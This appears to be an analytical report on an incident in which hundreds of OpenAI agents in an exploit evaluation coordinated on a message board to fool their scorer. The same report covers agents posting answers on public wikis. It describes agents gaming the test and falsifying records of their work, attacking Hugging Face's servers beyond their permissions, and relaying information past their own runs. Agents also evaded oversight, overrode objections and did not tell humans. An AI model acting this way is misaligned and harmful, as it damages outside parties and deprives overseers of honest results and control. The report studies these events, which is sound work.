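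Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would also check how an agent had obtained its flag. They spent the following days looking for a way to fool that check. They attacked Hugging Face as part of this search, hoping to find information there about how the scorer worked.

OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check, so any agent could have submitted its flag and passed. One mistaken reading of a paper had spread through the message board to hundreds of agents, which then organised their work around it.

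Wijk and colleagues had a model label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. According to its labels, 97 agents sought information about the scorer or access to it, 66 had a broader interest in gaining credentials or shared infrastructure, and 21 mentioned helping other agents or the group. The labels overlap, and the investigators did not check them in detail.

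A common aim is weak evidence of a system-level plan, since each agent could have wanted to fool the scorer to improve its own result. Better evidence is that some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks so that the others could learn from the outcome. These agents often had little to lose, because they believed the scorer would fail them anyway. OpenAI also reports that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and sought access and credentials that might be useful to the group. The theory of instrumental convergence predicts these subgoals, although here they served a shared project as well as each agent's own task.

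### How far the main coordinator's assignments reached

About ten hours after the first message, a second agent with the same task as PHASEONE10841 found the board. The second agent had a much larger budget, so PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of notes and let it take over the research. This successor became the most prominent coordinator of the effort to fool the scorer. It assigned agents to three broad approaches: changing the software under attack, falsifying the record of what an agent had done, and interfering with the scoring.

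The successor sent hundreds of assignments. Wijk and colleagues estimate that these made up about 10 per cent of all assignments on the board while it was active, falling from around 20 per cent on 9 July to about 5 per cent by 11 July. The percentages are rough because the investigators used different methods to identify the successor's assignments and to count the total, but other agents clearly sent most of them.

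The investigators also traced the assignments of 30 randomly chosen agents and found that 9 (30 per cent) had at some point received work that led back to the successor. Because the sample was small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15 to 50 per cent. Agents that received this work also may not have carried it out. The 30 per cent is compatible with the 10 per cent because agents that took on the successor's assignments often passed parts of them to others.

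In one project, for example, agents tried to observe the scoring and tell the others about it, which was difficult because an agent's run ended when it submitted its answer. The successor put a series of agents in charge of finding a way around this, and told them to recruit agents that had little budget left. After many failures, one recruit, with technical help from about half a dozen agents, arranged for a small piece of information about the scorer to reach the board after its own run had ended. The work had passed from a coordinator to a recruiter to a volunteer that could gain nothing from the result.

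### Changing course

Several times, agents on the board changed their plans after others reported something new. Some agents wanted to make their virtual computers restart and suspected that running out of memory would trigger a restart. Others reported restarts with no shortage of memory, so the group dropped that theory and later built automatic monitoring to collect better evidence. When one volunteer tried to force a restart and never reported back, other agents warned against repeating the test.

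The largest change came on 11 July, when one agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers. After another agent reproduced the result and posted it, hundreds of agents left other projects to join the attack. The share of agents on the board taking part rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent. Nobody could have scheduled this switch, because it depended on a discovery. It is therefore clearer evidence that the agents revised their plans than a second round of tasks from an orchestrator would be.

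Different agents led the attack. One of them, JAN183411, gained deeper access that afternoon and began assigning others to separate parts of the work. The successor also assigned some of the work, including a search for a connection between Hugging Face's systems and the test. The agents found none, and the successor seemed to lose interest. Its trace ends soon afterwards, so it may instead have run out of budget.

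The incident therefore shows common aims, division of labour, delegation and revision, but there is no evidence that any one agent had a plan for everything that happened. It looks more like several agents made their own plans while taking account of one another, which is the kind of interconnection Butterfill describes.

### What survived the agents

The handover from PHASEONE10841 let one line of work continue after the agent that began it had stopped. The board also preserved information that agents lost from their own contexts. Their virtual computers sometimes restarted and returned them to an earlier state, so they began keeping copies of their notes on the board. In its reasoning, one agent described finding messages that it had written but did not remember sending.

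The agents' organisation was more fragile than the information they shared. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, and Wijk and colleagues could not determine why. By early that morning, all eleven agents they ranked as the most important coordinators of the attack were gone. Activity fell well before Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July, although a new coordinator appeared that day.

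According to OpenAI, on 19 July agents based on a different internal model found credentials and code that the earlier agents had left in the shared service, and used them to regain administrator access to it. They didn't need to know the earlier agents' plan to use this material.

### Conflicts on the board

The agents invented rules to avoid damaging one another's work. An agent could post HOLD to ask others to wait, or VETO to block a proposal, and some shared files had a single owner. In one case, a file vanished and its owner did not respond. A teammate with a copy tested it, announced a countdown to give others time to object, and restored the file. The owner later thanked the teammate for taking over.

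These rules often failed. One agent announced a risky action, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, and went ahead when none came. Others overwrote shared work despite a HOLD or ignored requests to pause. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name and triggered an unwanted action, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically. But at least one agent seems to have acted on a signed instruction without checking the signature.

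The agents had not found a general way to fool the scorer by 13 July, when the investigation stops. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached some intermediate goals that even a long-running agent could not have reached alone, but they could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

### Agents that objected

Some agents refused to take part. OpenAI quotes one that saw others gaining control of Hugging Face's servers and wrote in its reasoning, "clearly unethical. We won't." Others took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. One agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access. A second agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person to get into a system), and the first agent dropped it.

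Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but such objections rarely changed what they did. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90 per cent of them joined it, some perhaps only briefly. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A search of all the traces found between three and six agents that considered telling a human what was happening, but none did.

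Many of these agents could see that they were attacking another company, and most of them carried on. A narrow brief may keep a subagent from recognising a harmful purpose and refusing because of it, but knowing the purpose was not enough to make most of these agents refuse.

### Why Cursor's shared file had a different result

Cursor's twenty agents also had a shared store and no appointed leader, but they made little progress. Four differences might explain why the agents on OpenAI's board did much more together.

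OpenAI's models were newer, as its agents ran half a year after Cursor described its shared file in January 2026. The internal research model had also been trained to persist and to collaborate with other agents. OpenAI believes that its agents' habit of improvising channels carried over from training in which working together through an official tool had helped. Conversely, Yan said that Devin did not message its sibling agents because its training had never required it to.

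The OpenAI agents also had a common obstacle. Hundreds of them were stuck on impossible tasks, and a single way to fool the scorer would have helped them all. An agent that shared a partial result could hope to use another agent's improvement on it. Cursor's agents were building a browser. Solving one hard part of a browser does not solve the others, and an agent could stay busy with small, safe changes.

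Cursor's agents had to update one file, at first by taking turns, while agents on the message board could add new entries without waiting. The list of entries grew so long that reading it became a burden, and some agents set up separate mailboxes. Waiting does not fully explain Cursor's result, because its agents still avoided responsibility after the team removed the locks that made them take turns.

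Coordinators emerged on the board but not at Cursor, and that difference itself needs explaining. The larger number of agents on the board may have helped. Suppose, for illustration, that one agent in a hundred would take charge of a group project without being told to. A group of 20 would have only an 18 per cent chance of containing at least one such agent (1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18), but a group of 1,200 would almost certainly contain several. The OpenAI agents also had unequal budgets, so those with plenty of time left could coordinate while those near the end of theirs ran the risky experiments.

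No experiment separates these explanations, and several factors may have combined. A researcher could test them by giving agents a harmless but secretly impossible task. The same agents would get either a single file or a message board, and the researcher would vary the group size and whether one solution would help everyone.

The contrast in results may also be smaller than it looks. Lin judged his agents by how much of a browser they had built, whereas the most striking figures from the OpenAI incident are counts of messages and participants. Lin suspects that most of the commits in Cursor's first attempt at SQLite were busywork, and some of the 70,000 messages and files may have been too. The attack on Hugging Face took real coordination, but it did not give the agents what they were looking for.

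### Separate test runs rather than subagents

Each of these agents had a complete task of its own and knew what it was; they were not subagents of one orchestrator. The incident shows that agents with separate contexts could find one another, share what they knew and form joint plans, but not that subagents with only a fragment of a task would work out the whole, or would pursue it if they did. The agents' common aim was also easier to discover than the purpose of a large software project, because they all had the same kind of test.

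The agents also did not resemble a product in ordinary use, because OpenAI had switched off safeguards to measure their full abilities. OpenAI later found that using the software and instructions from its products could reduce the rate at which a model would break into infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. Only about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents in the evaluation used the board.

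Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 traces to review, many of them millions of tokens long. They relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident, to read most of this material. They caught these agents making errors, and warn that their summaries may exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated the activity was. This makes it especially hard to judge whether there was a plan, because an agent that says it is following an organised plan may overstate how orderly the group was.

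The basic record is more secure. The investigators picked 100 messages at random and, for 99 of them, found the agent responsible in their set of traces. OpenAI set the dates they could cover, agreed the questions with them, and could remove confidential details from their report. They write that they would disclose any removal that was important to their conclusions. OpenAI's technical report drew on their work, so agreement between the two reports is not fully independent confirmation.

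### A second board on a public wiki

On the website collusion.wiki, outside researchers described another board in September 2026. They had found about 18,000 posts by AI agents on public wikis, mostly on a German-language one that people had edited only about twenty times in the previous decade. The agents were answering timed series of questions that required looking things up on the web. They were supposed to be able to read the internet but not write to it.

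Many agents received questions that others had already answered, so a shared answer could save a later agent the search. They asked for answers, pooled results and exchanged ways around their restrictions. Posting increased sharply on 16 June, and the agents made about 13,000 edits over the next seven days. When one agent noticed that an administrator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, it made a backup page whose name began with ZZZ. Agents can share answers and techniques without a system-level plan, so the posts are better evidence of pooled knowledge than of such a plan.

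The researchers believe these were internal OpenAI agents, but a different group from the one that attacked Hugging Face. Many of the agents used names that included "OpenAI", and 98.5 per cent of about 17,000 edits on the main wiki came from addresses on Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI uses. Visits from addresses registered to OpenAI's headquarters began on 21 June, and the posting almost stopped the next day.

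None of this establishes who ran the agents. An agent can give itself any name, and other companies also rent Microsoft's computers. The researchers thought it unlikely that an outside customer had run OpenAI's models there, given the scale and cost of more than 3,700 named agents over six weeks. Their most specific evidence is the timing of the visits, though it is circumstantial.

The researchers could read the agents' posts but not the reasoning behind them. If they are right about the source, the wiki is a second case in which isolated agents from the same company built a shared memory that nobody had given them. The wiki would then be better evidence of how OpenAI trained its agents in the first half of 2026 than of how agents behave in general.
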